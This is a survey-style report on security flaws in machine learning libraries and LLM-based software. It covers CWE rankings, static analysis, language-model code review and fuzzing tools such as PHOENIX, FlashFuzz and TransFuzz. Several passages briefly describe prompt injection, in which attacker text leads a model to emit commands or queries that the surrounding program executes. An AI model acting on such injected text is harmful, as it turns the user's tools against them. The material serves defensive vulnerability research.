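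### The CWE Top 25

MITRE publishes an annual list of the most dangerous types of weakness in all kinds of software, most recently the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). According to Appknox's *CWE Top 25*, the 2025 list draws on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025 and ranks each type by how often it occurs and how severe it tends to be.

The table below compares some of its entries with the ML flaws and with flaws in software built around language models, such as chat interfaces, agent frameworks and programs that serve models. The last column comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, which examined 295 GitHub advisories. An advisory can have several weakness types.

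| Weakness type | Rank in the 2025 Top 25 | Share of 683 flaws in ML libraries | Occurrences in 295 advisories for language-model software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 | No group | 19 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 2 | No group | 11 |
| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | 4 | No group | Outside the top ten |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 5 | 14.1%, with all other buffer errors | Outside the top ten |
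| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | No group | 18 |
| Command injection (CWE-78 and CWE-77) | 9 and 23 | No group | 19 and 22 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | No group | 24 |
| Null-pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 13 | 7.5% | Outside the top ten |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 15 | No group | 22 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | Not listed | 21.2% | Outside the top ten |
| Memory leak (CWE-401) | Not listed | 19.5% | Outside the top ten |

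Several of the leading types of flaw could hardly occur in an array library. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser, and in SQL injection, an attacker's text becomes part of a database query. Missing authorisation can occur only in a program whose users have different rights. ML libraries have no web pages or user accounts, but neither do most libraries for decoding images or compressing files. The contrast at the top of the list therefore comes largely from comparing libraries with applications.

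Memory errors are the main overlap, taking seven of the 25 places on the list. The two most common types in ML libraries are missing from it, but they aren't necessarily rare in other software. The ranking depends partly on severity, so a frequent but mild flaw such as a leak can be left off. An integer overflow may also appear in CVE records only as the buffer overflow it causes.

Unsafe deserialization has no group in the ML column for a different reason. Loading a pickle file ran code by design, so for years there were no fixes for a commit search to find. The 2021 cut-off also came before PyTorch introduced its restricted loader.

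MITRE also counts the CVEs of each type that appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It lists 20 for command injection (CWE-78), 12 for out-of-bounds writes, 11 for deserialization and none for null-pointer dereferences. Many flaws in ML libraries only crash the program, and attackers seem to have little use for those. Model loading is a more serious concern by this measure.

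### Software built around language models

The flaws in language-model software resemble those in ordinary web software far more than those in TensorFlow. Eight of the ten most common weakness types in the 295 advisories are also in the Top 25. The exceptions are uncontrolled resource consumption and inefficient regular expressions, which are text-search patterns that can take an extremely long time to run on certain inputs. The sample includes 35 advisories for packages whose main purpose is unrelated to language models.

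*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found no evidence of new weakness types specific to language models, while *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) classified 98 of 529 CVEs (18.5%) as specific to language-model systems. The results differ mostly because the studies define "specific" differently. The 2026 study uses the weakness type in the advisory, which describes the mistake in the code. The 2025 study counts a vulnerability as specific if it involves something characteristic of these systems, such as a model file, a prompt template or generated text.

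The 98 fall into four groups:

- 54 concern the handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets, including 28 cases of unsafe deserialization when loading a model;
- 24 arise because a program uses a model's output without checking it, for example by running generated code;
- 16 affect the platforms on which teams manage their models and prompts, mostly through poor access control;
- 4 concern communication between machines that train a model together.

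Nearly all of these flaws stem from conventional mistakes. A model file that runs code when opened is an ordinary case of CWE-502, and an image classifier saved as a pickle file has the same problem. One of the four training flaws is in PyTorch's distributed features, which people use for all kinds of networks. The 2025 study describes the access-control flaws as traditional ones that matter more in this setting.

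That leaves the 24 cases of unchecked output, or 4.5% of the 529, as the best candidates for a new kind of flaw. In these, an attacker writes text that leads the model to produce a harmful command or query, which the program then executes. The program should have treated the model's output as untrusted, which is familiar advice, but the attack works through a model whose behaviour is hard to predict.

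The 2026 study's negative finding is also weaker than it sounds, because the people who write advisories choose weakness types from the existing catalogue, and a type missing from the catalogue can't appear in a count of their labels. The team therefore relabelled 100 of the advisories using a list of risks in language-model applications from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. Of these, 44 involved the supply chain (such as vulnerable dependencies or plugins), 20 a model with too much freedom to act, and 18 prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes what the model does. Thirty-seven had more than one label.

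The labels describe different parts of the same event. If an attacker's text leads a model to pass a harmful argument to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command, the advisory may record only command injection. That label is correct and identifies what the developer needs to repair, but it leaves out how the attacker reached the flaw. The study used OWASP's 2025 list, and OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition, so repeating the study with that edition might divide the risks differently.

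The sources also differed, with about two-thirds of the 529 CVEs coming from huntr, which pays for vulnerability reports, while the 2026 study used only GitHub advisories. Path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, is the largest traditional group among the 529, at 22.9%, but only sixth in the 2026 study. Differences in what people were looking for could easily produce this gap.

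### Cause, trigger, attacker and symptom

The causes of flaws in ML libraries differ from those in ordinary software mainly in frequency. Every common cause also occurs in other C and C++ code, but errors in calculating sizes are much more common in ML libraries, where almost every kernel call multiplies sizes together.

Missing checks seem more distinctive than they are, because other researchers give them different names. Wei and colleagues describe a Linux flaw, CVE-2019-15117, in which the kernel accepted a block of data with an invalid length and then accessed memory out of range. They call this a configuration error, but researchers studying TensorFlow would probably call it a missing size check. Configuration errors make up 35.6% of Wei and colleagues' sample, so it may contain many more missing checks.

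The most likely difference in kind is the input that triggers the flaw. Injection flaws usually involve text that a program mistakes for instructions, such as a database command typed into a search box. A kernel more often fails on a combination of numbers that may each be valid, such as two sizes whose product is too large.

Operating systems and image decoders also have rules that relate several numbers to each other, but these are often published in a specification, while the equivalent rules for many ML operators are undocumented. The inputs that trigger ML flaws are therefore fundamentally different from those that trigger a typical web flaw, but only somewhat different from those that trigger flaws in other low-level code.

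Developers of a web application normally know which input comes from strangers, whereas a library has to rely on the program that calls it to make that distinction. This is true of all libraries. Machine learning is unusual in how often people run strangers' programs, in the form of models. Documents with embedded macros have long posed a similar risk, so this too is a difference in frequency. Much of the remaining difference comes from how vulnerabilities are recorded, since each project's threat model determines which attackers count.

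The difference in symptoms mostly reflects differences in the records. Harzevili and colleagues call crashes the dominant result in ML libraries, but segmentation faults and other crashes together make up 46% of their sample, and the largest single group is excessive use of memory or other resources. Their keyword search probably favoured crashes as well as leaks.

Crashes are also to be expected in a sample with so many memory errors. Tan and colleagues found that a memory bug was almost six times as likely as the average bug to cause a crash in Apache, and about three times as likely in Mozilla.

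Data leaks seem to be absent from ML libraries for a similar reason. Wei and colleagues found that security bugs in general software mainly caused data leaks and denial of service, but they worked from CVE records, which describe what an attacker could achieve. Commits usually describe what the developer saw, so the same out-of-bounds read could appear as a data leak in Firefox and as a segmentation fault in TensorFlow.

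Wrong results that go unnoticed are a partial exception. Incorrect behaviour was the most common effect of bugs in all three general projects, so it isn't peculiar to ML libraries. But a matrix with wrong entries looks like any other matrix, so the error is harder to notice than a menu that opens the wrong window.

### Does CWE need new categories?

Lai and colleagues added types for tensor properties and algorithm parameters, and there is a reasonable case for adding such types to the official list. Missing checks rank first when the added types are used, whereas under the official types many of the same flaws are spread across categories that name only a consequence.

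However, the CWE catalogue already has fairly precise entries for these mistakes. CWE-1284 covers a wrong size or length in the input, CWE-1285 a wrong index or offset, CWE-1287 a wrong type, and CWE-1288 parts of the input that contradict each other. These entries could describe most cases of a bad shape, index or dtype, or of mismatched tensors. Lai and colleagues themselves put nearly a quarter of their deep-learning subset under CWE-1284.

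The organisations that issue CVE records seldom choose these CWE entries, as the records for TensorFlow's missing checks show. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, before CWE existed, people often described a flaw by the attack or the consequence instead of the underlying condition. Many CVE records for ML libraries still do this. A new CWE entry for tensors wouldn't help much if the same organisations ignored it too.

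A type reserved for tensors would also make comparisons harder. The Linux flaw with the invalid length and a TensorFlow kernel with an unchecked size involve the same mistake and need the same kind of repair. Putting them under different numbers would make ML libraries look more unusual than they are. Adding tensor examples to the existing entries would be more useful, because it would help people labelling flaws recognise the match.

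MITRE has so far added AI-related entries mainly for the behaviour of models. Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company that took part in the effort, reports that the first new ones came out in CWE 4.15 in July 2024. They included CWE-1426, which concerns programs that don't properly check the output of generative AI. Inventive HQ's *CWE-1446* lists four members in MITRE's category for weaknesses specific to AI, none of which concerns a library's arithmetic or memory handling. The four cover unchecked output, inputs altered to fool a recognition system, untrusted text in prompts, and unsafe settings for running a model.

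MITRE's companion category, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, has 16 members, including path traversal, command injection and code injection, according to Inventive HQ's *CWE-1447*. MITRE prohibits labelling a vulnerability with either category, since both exist only to help people browse the catalogue. The division into two categories fits the evidence from language-model software, where most flaws are familiar and a small number depend on how a model responds to text.

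In version 4.20 of CWE, MITRE noted that it was still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. For example, "prompt injection" describes what an attacker does, but the mistake may lie in how a program builds its prompt, how it uses the answer, or both. MITRE's plans for CWE 5.0, due on 28 October, included a way to record that two entries overlap, which could help with such cases (*News & Events*, 2026).

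*Position* (2024), a paper on the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities, argues much more strongly that applying existing methods from cybersecurity to AI security "is doomed to fail". This is plausible for some attacks on a model's behaviour, where there may be no faulty line of code to repair. It describes ML libraries poorly, because their vulnerability records can include a version, a function and a patch, and the main shortcoming of these records is often an imprecise weakness type.

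## What static analysis and language-model code review can find

Detection tools often organize their rules by CWE type, so imprecise types also affect developers who want to find flaws before anyone reports them. These developers can use static analysis, which searches source code without running it. It needs no test inputs or GPU, and it can cover code that tests rarely reach. The standard tools have found almost none of the known flaws in ML libraries, but tools built on language models have begun to find new ones.

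### How the ordinary tools work

The simplest tools treat source code as plain text. Flawfinder and RATS have lists of more than 200 C and C++ functions that programmers often misuse, such as those that copy text without limiting its length. They flag every call to a function on the list, even in a file that doesn't compile. But a text search can't detect a length check one line earlier, so many of the warnings are false.

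Cppcheck turns code into a syntax tree, a structure that identifies, for example, the array and the index in a statement. It can then compare the index with the size of the array. Facebook's Infer and the Clang static analyzer also follow data from one statement to the next and from one function into another. If a function can return a null pointer and its caller uses the result without testing it, these tools can connect the null return to the unchecked use. To find out-of-bounds accesses, Infer estimates the lowest and highest values an index can take and compares that range with the size of the buffer.

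These analyses each cover only one language. The Clang analyzer doesn't examine the Python code that calls a C++ function, and Bandit, a common security checker for Python, doesn't examine the C++.

### Five tools on 410 known flaws

In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues tested the five C and C++ tools on flaws that developers had already fixed. Much of this team had also compiled the sample of 683 flaws. For the test, they collected 410 fixing commits: 245 from TensorFlow, 60 from MXNet (an Apache deep-learning framework), 58 from PyTorch and 47 from mlpack. They used "vulnerability" for any software defect, so not all 410 are security flaws.

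They counted a detection in three steps:

1. They took the files that a repair had changed, in the version before the repair, and ran the tools on them.
2. A program compared the lines that drew a warning with the lines that the repair had changed, and kept the warnings that overlapped.
3. Two of the researchers read each remaining warning and decided whether it described the flaw. They also kept a warning on another line if they could trace the repaired variables to it.

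| Tool | Warnings | Correct warnings | Flaws found | Share of the 410 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | 85 | 9 | 5 | 1.2% |
| RATS | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Cppcheck | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Infer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Clang static analyzer | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All five | 408 | 13 | 6 | 1.5% |

(The Clang figure comes from a separate count, because its warnings have no CWE numbers. That count gives different totals for the other tools, including 168 for RATS.)

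The published paper reports finding five flaws in one place and four in another. An earlier version, *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), reports six. The detailed list has eight entries in six files, so six seems right. Both versions give the share of flaws found as 0.01%, probably because someone put a percent sign after the fraction 0.01. The published paper also lists Flawfinder as finding 4.95% of the flaws and RATS 3.07%, but neither figure matches five or three detections out of 410.

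Even the count of six may be too high. The warning has the same weakness type as the flaw in only one of the eight entries, and Flawfinder's one success in TensorFlow looks like luck. The developers had prevented a stack overflow by giving each thread a larger stack. The line that set the size called `absl::StrCat`, which joins pieces of text, and Flawfinder's list contains an unsafe Microsoft function called `StrCat`.

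The tools found 2 of the 86 integer overflows. Although Infer was designed to look for leaks, deadlocks and null pointers, the tools found none of the 45 races, 43 memory leaks, 34 null-pointer dereferences, 27 uses of uninitialised resources or 26 infinite loops, which together make up 43% of the sample.

For ordinary software, the paper cites a 2022 test by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner in which static tools detected between 20% and 53% of the known vulnerabilities in 27 projects. The gap between the two tests' detection rates is large, though they may have counted detections differently. Part of the gap may come from the setup of the 2023 test. Infer needs the commands that compile each file, and it gave no warnings for mlpack or MXNet, so it may not have processed many of their files.

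### Tensor shapes and the libraries' own macros

A list of risky functions helps a tool find bugs that come from the functions themselves. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues contrast two buffer overflows, one in Linux and one in TensorFlow. The Linux code added up the results of `snprintf`, which returns the length the full text needs even when it cuts the text short, so the total could point past the end of the buffer. The developers replaced `snprintf` with `scnprintf`, which returns the length it wrote. A tool with `snprintf` on its list has a good chance of finding this mistake.

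The TensorFlow code created a list with one entry per dimension of a tensor and then wrote to the first entry. If the tensor is a scalar, it has no dimensions, so the list is empty and the write lands outside it. No function in this code has a suspicious name, so a tool has to account for tensors with no dimensions to find the flaw.

Other flaws arise when code relies on a rule about rank that appears only in a comment. In one TensorFlow example, a shape-inference function reads the second dimension of one input and the third dimension of another. The developers had written "assumes rank >= 2" and "assumes rank >= 3" beside these lines, but the code checked neither. Ordinary tools ignore comments, and their rules don't connect reading a third dimension with a rank of at least three.

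The libraries' own functions and macros are another obstacle to static analysis. In CVE-2022-23585, TensorFlow leaked memory when it decoded a malformed PNG image, because a failed `OP_REQUIRES` check made the kernel exit before it freed its buffers. To find this leak, a tool has to treat the macro as a possible exit and `png::CommonFreeDecode` as the function that frees the memory. Macros are already expanded in compiled code, so for tools that analyze it, the unfamiliar function is the harder part.

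Checks that run only in debug builds can also mislead a tool. A function in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, takes two shapes and returns a size that they should have in common. It compared the two sizes with a debug-only macro and then returned the first. In released software the sizes could therefore differ, and a kernel could run past the end of the smaller tensor. The repaired function returns the smaller size. A tool that treats every check as active will miss this flaw, but one that ignores the libraries' checks will raise false alarms where a check already prevents the problem.

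The tools also miss bugs that are not specific to these libraries. One memory leak in MXNet arose because the code allocated an array but stored it in a type of pointer meant for a single object. This is an ordinary C++ mistake, so better knowledge of ML libraries would not have helped the tools find it.

### Rules that span Python and C++

Some flaws, such as the missing rank check in EmbeddingBag, can't be found by analyzing the Python code or the kernel alone. Yang and colleagues explain that Bandit can read the Python rule about rank and the Clang analyzer can read the kernel that breaks it, but neither tool can read both.

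The same gap produces false alarms, because the Clang analyzer warns about C++ code that would fail only on inputs an earlier layer rejects. When Yang and colleagues ran both tools on all the PyTorch code each could read, Bandit raised 172 alarms, one of them real, and the Clang analyzer raised 218, all false.

The language gap between Python and C++ may be less of an obstacle than these results suggest, because a kernel should check its inputs whatever the Python layer does. A rule that required a rank check before any use of a dimension would flag EmbeddingBag from the C++ code alone. But it would also flag every kernel whose C++ callers had already done the check, unless the tool could follow the call through the dispatcher.

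### PHOENIX

Yang and colleagues built PHOENIX to connect the two languages. It starts from 56 descriptions of mistakes: the 40 PyTorch fixes that the team had picked by hand, and 16 entries from the 2025 CWE Top 25 that could apply to a framework. For each description, a language model (GPT-5.4) does the following:

1. It summarises the mistake as a general pattern.
2. It names a function or other identifier in PyTorch that may contain the same mistake. If a search of the code finds nothing by that name, it can try twice more.
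3. It reads the code that the search returned and writes a record of how tensor properties pass through it.
4. It checks the record for inconsistencies and reports either a bug or no bug.

The record in step 3 lists transfers from one program object to another, such as from a Python argument to a pointer in a C++ kernel. For each one, it gives the language on both sides, the kind of transfer (such as a conversion, a check or an in-place change), the properties involved (such as shape, dtype or stride), and the relevant code. The model can then compare the two sides without working through two programming languages at once.

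One of the bugs was in the code that computes gradients for three-dimensional average pooling. For a batch of tensors with depth $D$, height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ channels, with the channels stored last, sample $n$ starts at element

$$n \times D \times H \times W \times C$$

PyTorch's CPU kernel left the depth $D$ out of its address calculation, so for the second sample in a batch it read gradients from the second depth slice of the first sample. The wrong position always comes before the right one, so the read stays inside the tensor and nothing crashes. The record includes the depth among the tensor's properties but not in the address calculation, and PHOENIX reported this mismatch. The fix added the missing factor.

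PHOENIX raised 36 alarms on a development version of PyTorch. Yang and colleagues judged 31 of them to be real bugs and the other five (13.9%) to be false alarms. PyTorch's developers confirmed 26 of the 31 and merged 20 of the team's fixes. If the five unconfirmed bugs were also false alarms, the share of false alarms would rise to 28%, still far below that of Bandit or the Clang analyzer. The team also ran two fuzzers, which together found only one of the 31 bugs.

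| Part of PyTorch | Reported | Confirmed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU code | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| CUDA code | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Code for Apple's GPUs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other components | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 26 | 20 |

The CWE entries led PHOENIX to more bugs than PyTorch's past fixes did. It found 8 bugs without the CWE entries and 23 without the past fixes. These add up to the 31 it found with both, and the alarms likewise add up to 36, so each bug apparently came from only one of the two sources. That is about 1.4 bugs per CWE entry and 0.2 per past fix. Retrieving code from PyTorch before writing the records also mattered. Without this step, 26 of the model's 43 alarms (60%) were false.

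Yang and colleagues do not report PHOENIX's running time, token use or cost. They processed each of the 56 descriptions ten times, for 560 runs. If every run repeated all the steps, each would take four to six model calls, or roughly 2,200 to 3,400 in total. PHOENIX doesn't execute PyTorch, so it needs no GPU to check GPU code. The larger expense is probably paying people to verify the alarms and write the repairs.

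The paper also doesn't count how many of the 31 bugs are security flaws or give a CVE number for any of them. The causes it lists range from mishandled pointers and unsafely constructed commands to wrong diagnostic information and slow algorithms. It describes three bugs in detail. The pooling bug gives wrong gradients, while the miscalculated channel limit and the late check of an error buffer could each cause an invalid memory access. The channel limit is part of PyTorch's distributed features, which the project considers safe only on internal networks, so the project might not accept even that bug as a vulnerability. The evidence that PHOENIX finds bugs is good, but how useful it is for finding vulnerabilities is still unclear.

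### What general models have found

AI laboratories have published much larger numbers for ordinary software. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 different Linux kernel flaws that could give a user full control of a machine. The agents found them in one scan, at about $1,280 per flaw. Among general software projects, the Linux kernel has the mix of security flaws most similar to that of ML libraries, so a similar scan of TensorFlow or PyTorch might find many flaws. No laboratory seems to have published one yet.

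Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. None of the CVE records or GitHub advisories it lists is for an ML library. This is only weak evidence that Claude found no flaws in ML libraries, because Anthropic withholds a project's name until the deadline for a fix has passed, and most of the findings are still secret.

Two published findings come close. One is an out-of-bounds read in OpenEXR, an image library that Xiao and colleagues listed in 2017 among the flawed dependencies of deep-learning frameworks. The other is in open62541, a communication library for industrial machines, where multiplying an array's dimensions could overflow and lead to a write at a wrong address. The same mistake occurs in tensor libraries, and current models can evidently find it in C code. Anthropic's figures don't separate flaws that Claude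 found by reading code from those it found by running a program, and several of the published titles describe crashes under a memory checker.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that a project won't fix, for instance because they fall outside its threat model. ML libraries have narrow threat models, so their developers might accept a much smaller share. Of the flaws the firms assessed, Claude had rated 302 as critical, and the firms agreed on 170 (56%).

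Language models have also found flaws in the programs around the libraries. Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a group of agents that starts from one published flaw and looks for the same mistake in other projects. In a test on 20 repositories, it started from 8 published flaws and reported 31 candidates, of which 24 (77%) were real. By the time of the paper, 11 of the flaws had been acknowledged by the projects and 4 had CVE numbers.

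LLaMA-Factory, a program for adapting language models, passed a user-supplied file path to `torch.load` without protection. InfraScope found the same problem in ms-swift, a similar program, where the path went through a command that started another process. A tool that followed only function calls would have lost track of the path. Checking similar code for a known flaw might also work between similar operators inside PyTorch, such as the two embedding operators.

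By 4 December 2026, Debian listed eight recent CVEs for PyTorch, all about loading or saving files. They include four cases of unsafe deserialization and one command injection in a loader for compiled models. Debian's list doesn't show whether a person or a model found them. These CVEs show that a warning about file loading or command construction can be worth reading, even though Yang and colleagues found that most of Bandit's warnings of this sort were harmless.

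### Complaints from maintainers

A model can produce a plausible report in seconds, but a maintainer may need hours to check it. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), most automated reports were at first "AI Slop", but their quality improved markedly a few months into 2026. In May, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) still described maintainers struggling with junk, and an OpenSSF working group was preparing policy templates to help them.

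The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, later wrote on the blog daniel.haxx.se that "the slop reports are practically gone" since the spring. Experiences probably differ between projects, and curl's may not be typical of ML libraries.

Correct reports also take maintainers time. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* criticizes AI-written reports for often being as long as a blog post, which makes it slow to check whether the flaw is real. By November, projects had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, about one in eight. Anthropic lowered its totals that month after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of each other.

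Some maintainers of numerical and ML software have set conditions on AI-assisted submissions, such as llama.cpp's refusal of reports written entirely by AI. On NumPy's mailing list, a participant named Sebastian (2026) was happy to be "rather ruthless" in closing issues and code changes of doubtful origin, especially if the contributor had not disclosed the use of a tool. Sebastian objected to contributors who don't understand what they submit and so "shift work on maintainers", but accepted code written largely by a tool if the contributor understood it.

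On NumPy's security page, the maintainers ask reporters to describe how an attack would work, and in particular whether the attacker must already be able to call NumPy functions freely. If so, they treat the flaw as an ordinary bug. But they say malicious values in array data should never give an attacker additional privileges if the program reads the data through a safe function. A language model can't determine which case applies from a C function alone, but it might if it also reads the policy and traces where the data come from.

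## What fuzzing can find

A fuzzer produces an input that makes the library fail, so a maintainer can verify the report by running a short program, whereas warnings from static analysis need interpretation. However, a fuzzer only finds flaws in code that its inputs reach, and most arbitrary inputs to an ML library fail the first input check.

### Why random bytes rarely reach the arithmetic

Coverage-guided fuzzers such as libFuzzer have found bugs in operating systems, compilers and network programs. They take a string of bytes, change it at random, and keep any version that makes the program run code it had not run before. This suits programs that read files, because a file is already a string of bytes. But an operator takes tensors and settings that must fit together, so someone first has to write a harness, a small program that turns the bytes into arguments.

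A harness that always builds proper tensors is still not enough. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, list the main rules for TensorFlow's `Conv2D`, which slides a filter over a batch of images. The input and the filter must both have rank 4, and the input must have one of six dtypes. The filter's channel count must fit the input's, and the first and last of the four strides must be 1. Suppose a harness picks dtypes from 20 options, ranks from 0 to 4 and every other number from 16 values, all with equal probability. The share of calls that satisfy these rules is then

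$$\frac{6}{20} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{16} \approx 0.000003$$

or about one in 340,000. The other calls only test the code that rejects bad input.

A fuzzer that made only valid calls would miss many bugs, because a missing check matters only when an operator receives input it should have rejected. A good test follows enough rules to reach the kernel but breaks one that the library doesn't enforce.

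### Rules from documentation, code and past flaws

Several tools from around 2022 inferred what valid arguments look like. FreeFuzz ran open-source programs on a library modified to record the types and values they passed to each function. DocTer extracted rules about types, shapes and ranges from the documentation, which often omits some of these rules. ACETest later traced the kernels' error-handling code back to the arguments that a caller controls.

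To build IvySyn, Christou and colleagues read 240 CVE records and wrote routines that produce similar troublesome values, such as very large numbers and tensors with empty shapes, according to *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). IvySyn passes these values straight to the C++ kernels, where every argument has a declared type, and then converts a crashing call into a Python program that also crashes. In 2022 the team reported 39 CVEs found this way. But IvySyn's hand-written list of values had no tensors of complex numbers, and one of those later exposed a bug in PyTorch's `torch.all` that had been present in the version IvySyn tested.

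Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, in *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, based Orion's rules on a broader set of past flaws, drawn from 376 records for TensorFlow and PyTorch. (*Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing* describes the same collection and is probably an earlier version of the paper.) The most common rule, which covers 85 of the records, is to pass tensors whose shapes don't match. Other rules supply negative numbers, NaN or empty values. Orion also tests the internal Python functions between the public interface and the kernels. These functions usually have little documentation.

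The team reported 135 problems in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1, and developers confirmed 76. The paper counts 69 of the 76 as new and 7 as already fixed, so the seven may be old bugs that the developers had repaired before they received the reports. To keep the test fair, the team took its rules only from earlier releases, but for PyTorch these ran up to 1.13.0, which differs little from 1.13.1.

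DFUZZ, a tool by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gets its rules from the `TORCH_CHECK` statements that PyTorch developers have already written to reject invalid inputs. The language model GPT-3.5 turned the checks in PyTorch's core tensor code into 132 unusual conditions, such as a tensor of complex numbers. It then wrote programs that applied each condition to other functions with the same types of argument. This method has a good chance of exposing cases where one operator has a check and a similar one lacks it, as happened with PyTorch's two embedding operators.

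DFUZZ found 37 bugs, 10 in PyTorch 2.2.1 and 27 in TensorFlow 2.15, although all its rules came from PyTorch. The DFUZZ paper suggests that other fuzzers had already tested PyTorch more heavily. The difference probably also reflects how the two frameworks fail. Of the TensorFlow bugs, 24 aborted the process, while none of the PyTorch bugs did. PyTorch's checks normally raise an exception, which a fuzzer treats as correct behaviour, whereas TensorFlow's `CHECK` ends the process. The same bad input can therefore count as a bug in TensorFlow but not in PyTorch.

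### Language models as test writers

TitanFuzz, from 2023, was one of the first fuzzers to use language models to write tests. One model wrote short programs that called a given function, and a second rewrote parts of them to produce variants. TitanFuzz didn't need hand-written rules because the models, trained on large amounts of code, often generated arguments that belong together. In the DFUZZ team's comparison, TitanFuzz called 1,329 of 1,593 PyTorch functions and 2,215 of 3,316 TensorFlow functions. It needed 39,825 model requests for PyTorch, compared with 2,839 for DFUZZ.

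TitanFuzz tests one function at a time, so it can miss bugs that appear only when several operators interact. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, built FUEL to test small models made of several operators, in a loop:

1. One language model writes a small neural network and its input.
2. FUEL runs the network with and without compilation.
3. A second model reads the outcome, which may be newly covered code, a suspected bug or an error message, and suggests what to try next.
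4. A search procedure picks one to three operators for the next test and favours those that FUEL has rarely used.

If a network fails in both modes, FUEL treats it as invalid and tries to repair it, so it can miss a bug that makes both modes fail. In one experiment, FUEL repaired 121 of 228 invalid networks, and two of the repaired networks revealed new bugs.

In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, FUEL found 8 bugs with 3,587 tests. NeuRI, which infers its rules from recorded calls, found 2 with 632,310 tests, and TitanFuzz found none with 40,721, although it ran slightly more lines of the framework's code than FUEL did. The team measured only Python lines, so the line counts give little information about the kernels. The comparison also favours FUEL because the team looked for differences between compiled and uncompiled code, which single-function tests seldom expose.

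Qin, Naziri and colleagues built FlashFuzz for their study. It uses a language model only to write the harness, and libFuzzer does the rest. The harness maps arbitrary bytes onto allowed values, fills in values that must be fixed (such as a stride of 1), and computes dependent values from earlier ones (such as the filter's channel count from the input's). The model wrote working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions.

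FlashFuzz's main advantage is speed. Given ten minutes for each of 469 PyTorch functions, it generated about 244 million inputs, while TitanFuzz generated about 207,000. Roughly two-thirds of each tool's inputs were valid. FlashFuzz found 17 different crashes in PyTorch and TitanFuzz found one. In TensorFlow, FlashFuzz found 25 and TitanFuzz found 13, but only one crash was common to both. TitanFuzz therefore found 12 crashes that FlashFuzz missed, so it is worth using both.

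### How a fuzzer decides that something is wrong

An oracle is the rule for deciding whether a test result is wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, meaning that the program aborts or the operating system stops it. An ordinary exception doesn't count, because the library should reject bad input.

A crash oracle misses invalid memory accesses that land on valid addresses. A fuzzer can catch these by running the library under a memory checker, such as compute-sanitizer, which GPU-Fuzz uses. Memory checking matters most on GPUs, where most of the invalid memory accesses that Li and colleagues found gave no other sign.

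For wrong numbers, fuzzers mostly compare two back ends that should agree, such as the CPU and the GPU, or compiled and uncompiled code. They can't demand exact equality, because the order of additions alone can change the last digits of a floating-point result. FUEL accepts a result $a$ against a reference value $b$ if

$$|a - b| \le 0.001 + 0.001 \times |b|$$

At a reference value of 10, FUEL permits a difference of 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, so it accepts 10.010 and flags 10.012. FlashFuzz uses a relative tolerance ten times as large, which would permit a difference of 0.101 at that value if it also adds the two terms.

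The fixed part of the tolerance can hide errors in small numbers. If the right answer is 0.0005, FUEL's rule accepts anything from about −0.0005 to 0.0015, which includes results with the wrong sign. Gradients and probabilities are often that small. Reducing the fixed part would catch more errors but also flag more harmless rounding. A comparison also misses an error if both back ends make it, as the two GPU back ends did with very long `arange` tensors.

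### Transferring silent bugs

Many silent errors don't show up as a disagreement between two back ends, so each needs its own rule, or oracle, for what the correct result is. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take these rules from past bug reports. Their tool, TransFuzz, processed 7,466 PyTorch issues and extracted from each the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the fault and the way to recognise it. It then looked for functions with a similar purpose and used a language model to adapt the test and its oracle to them.

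The adapted oracle can be wrong. In one case, the original bug was that multiplication gave different results when its two inputs were swapped. TransFuzz applied the same check to a function that computes remainders, where the order of the inputs is supposed to matter. The tool therefore asks a language model to compare each alarm with the original bug and discard implausible ones. After this step, 28.58% of the alarms about silent bugs were still false, or roughly 12 false alarms alongside 31 real bugs.

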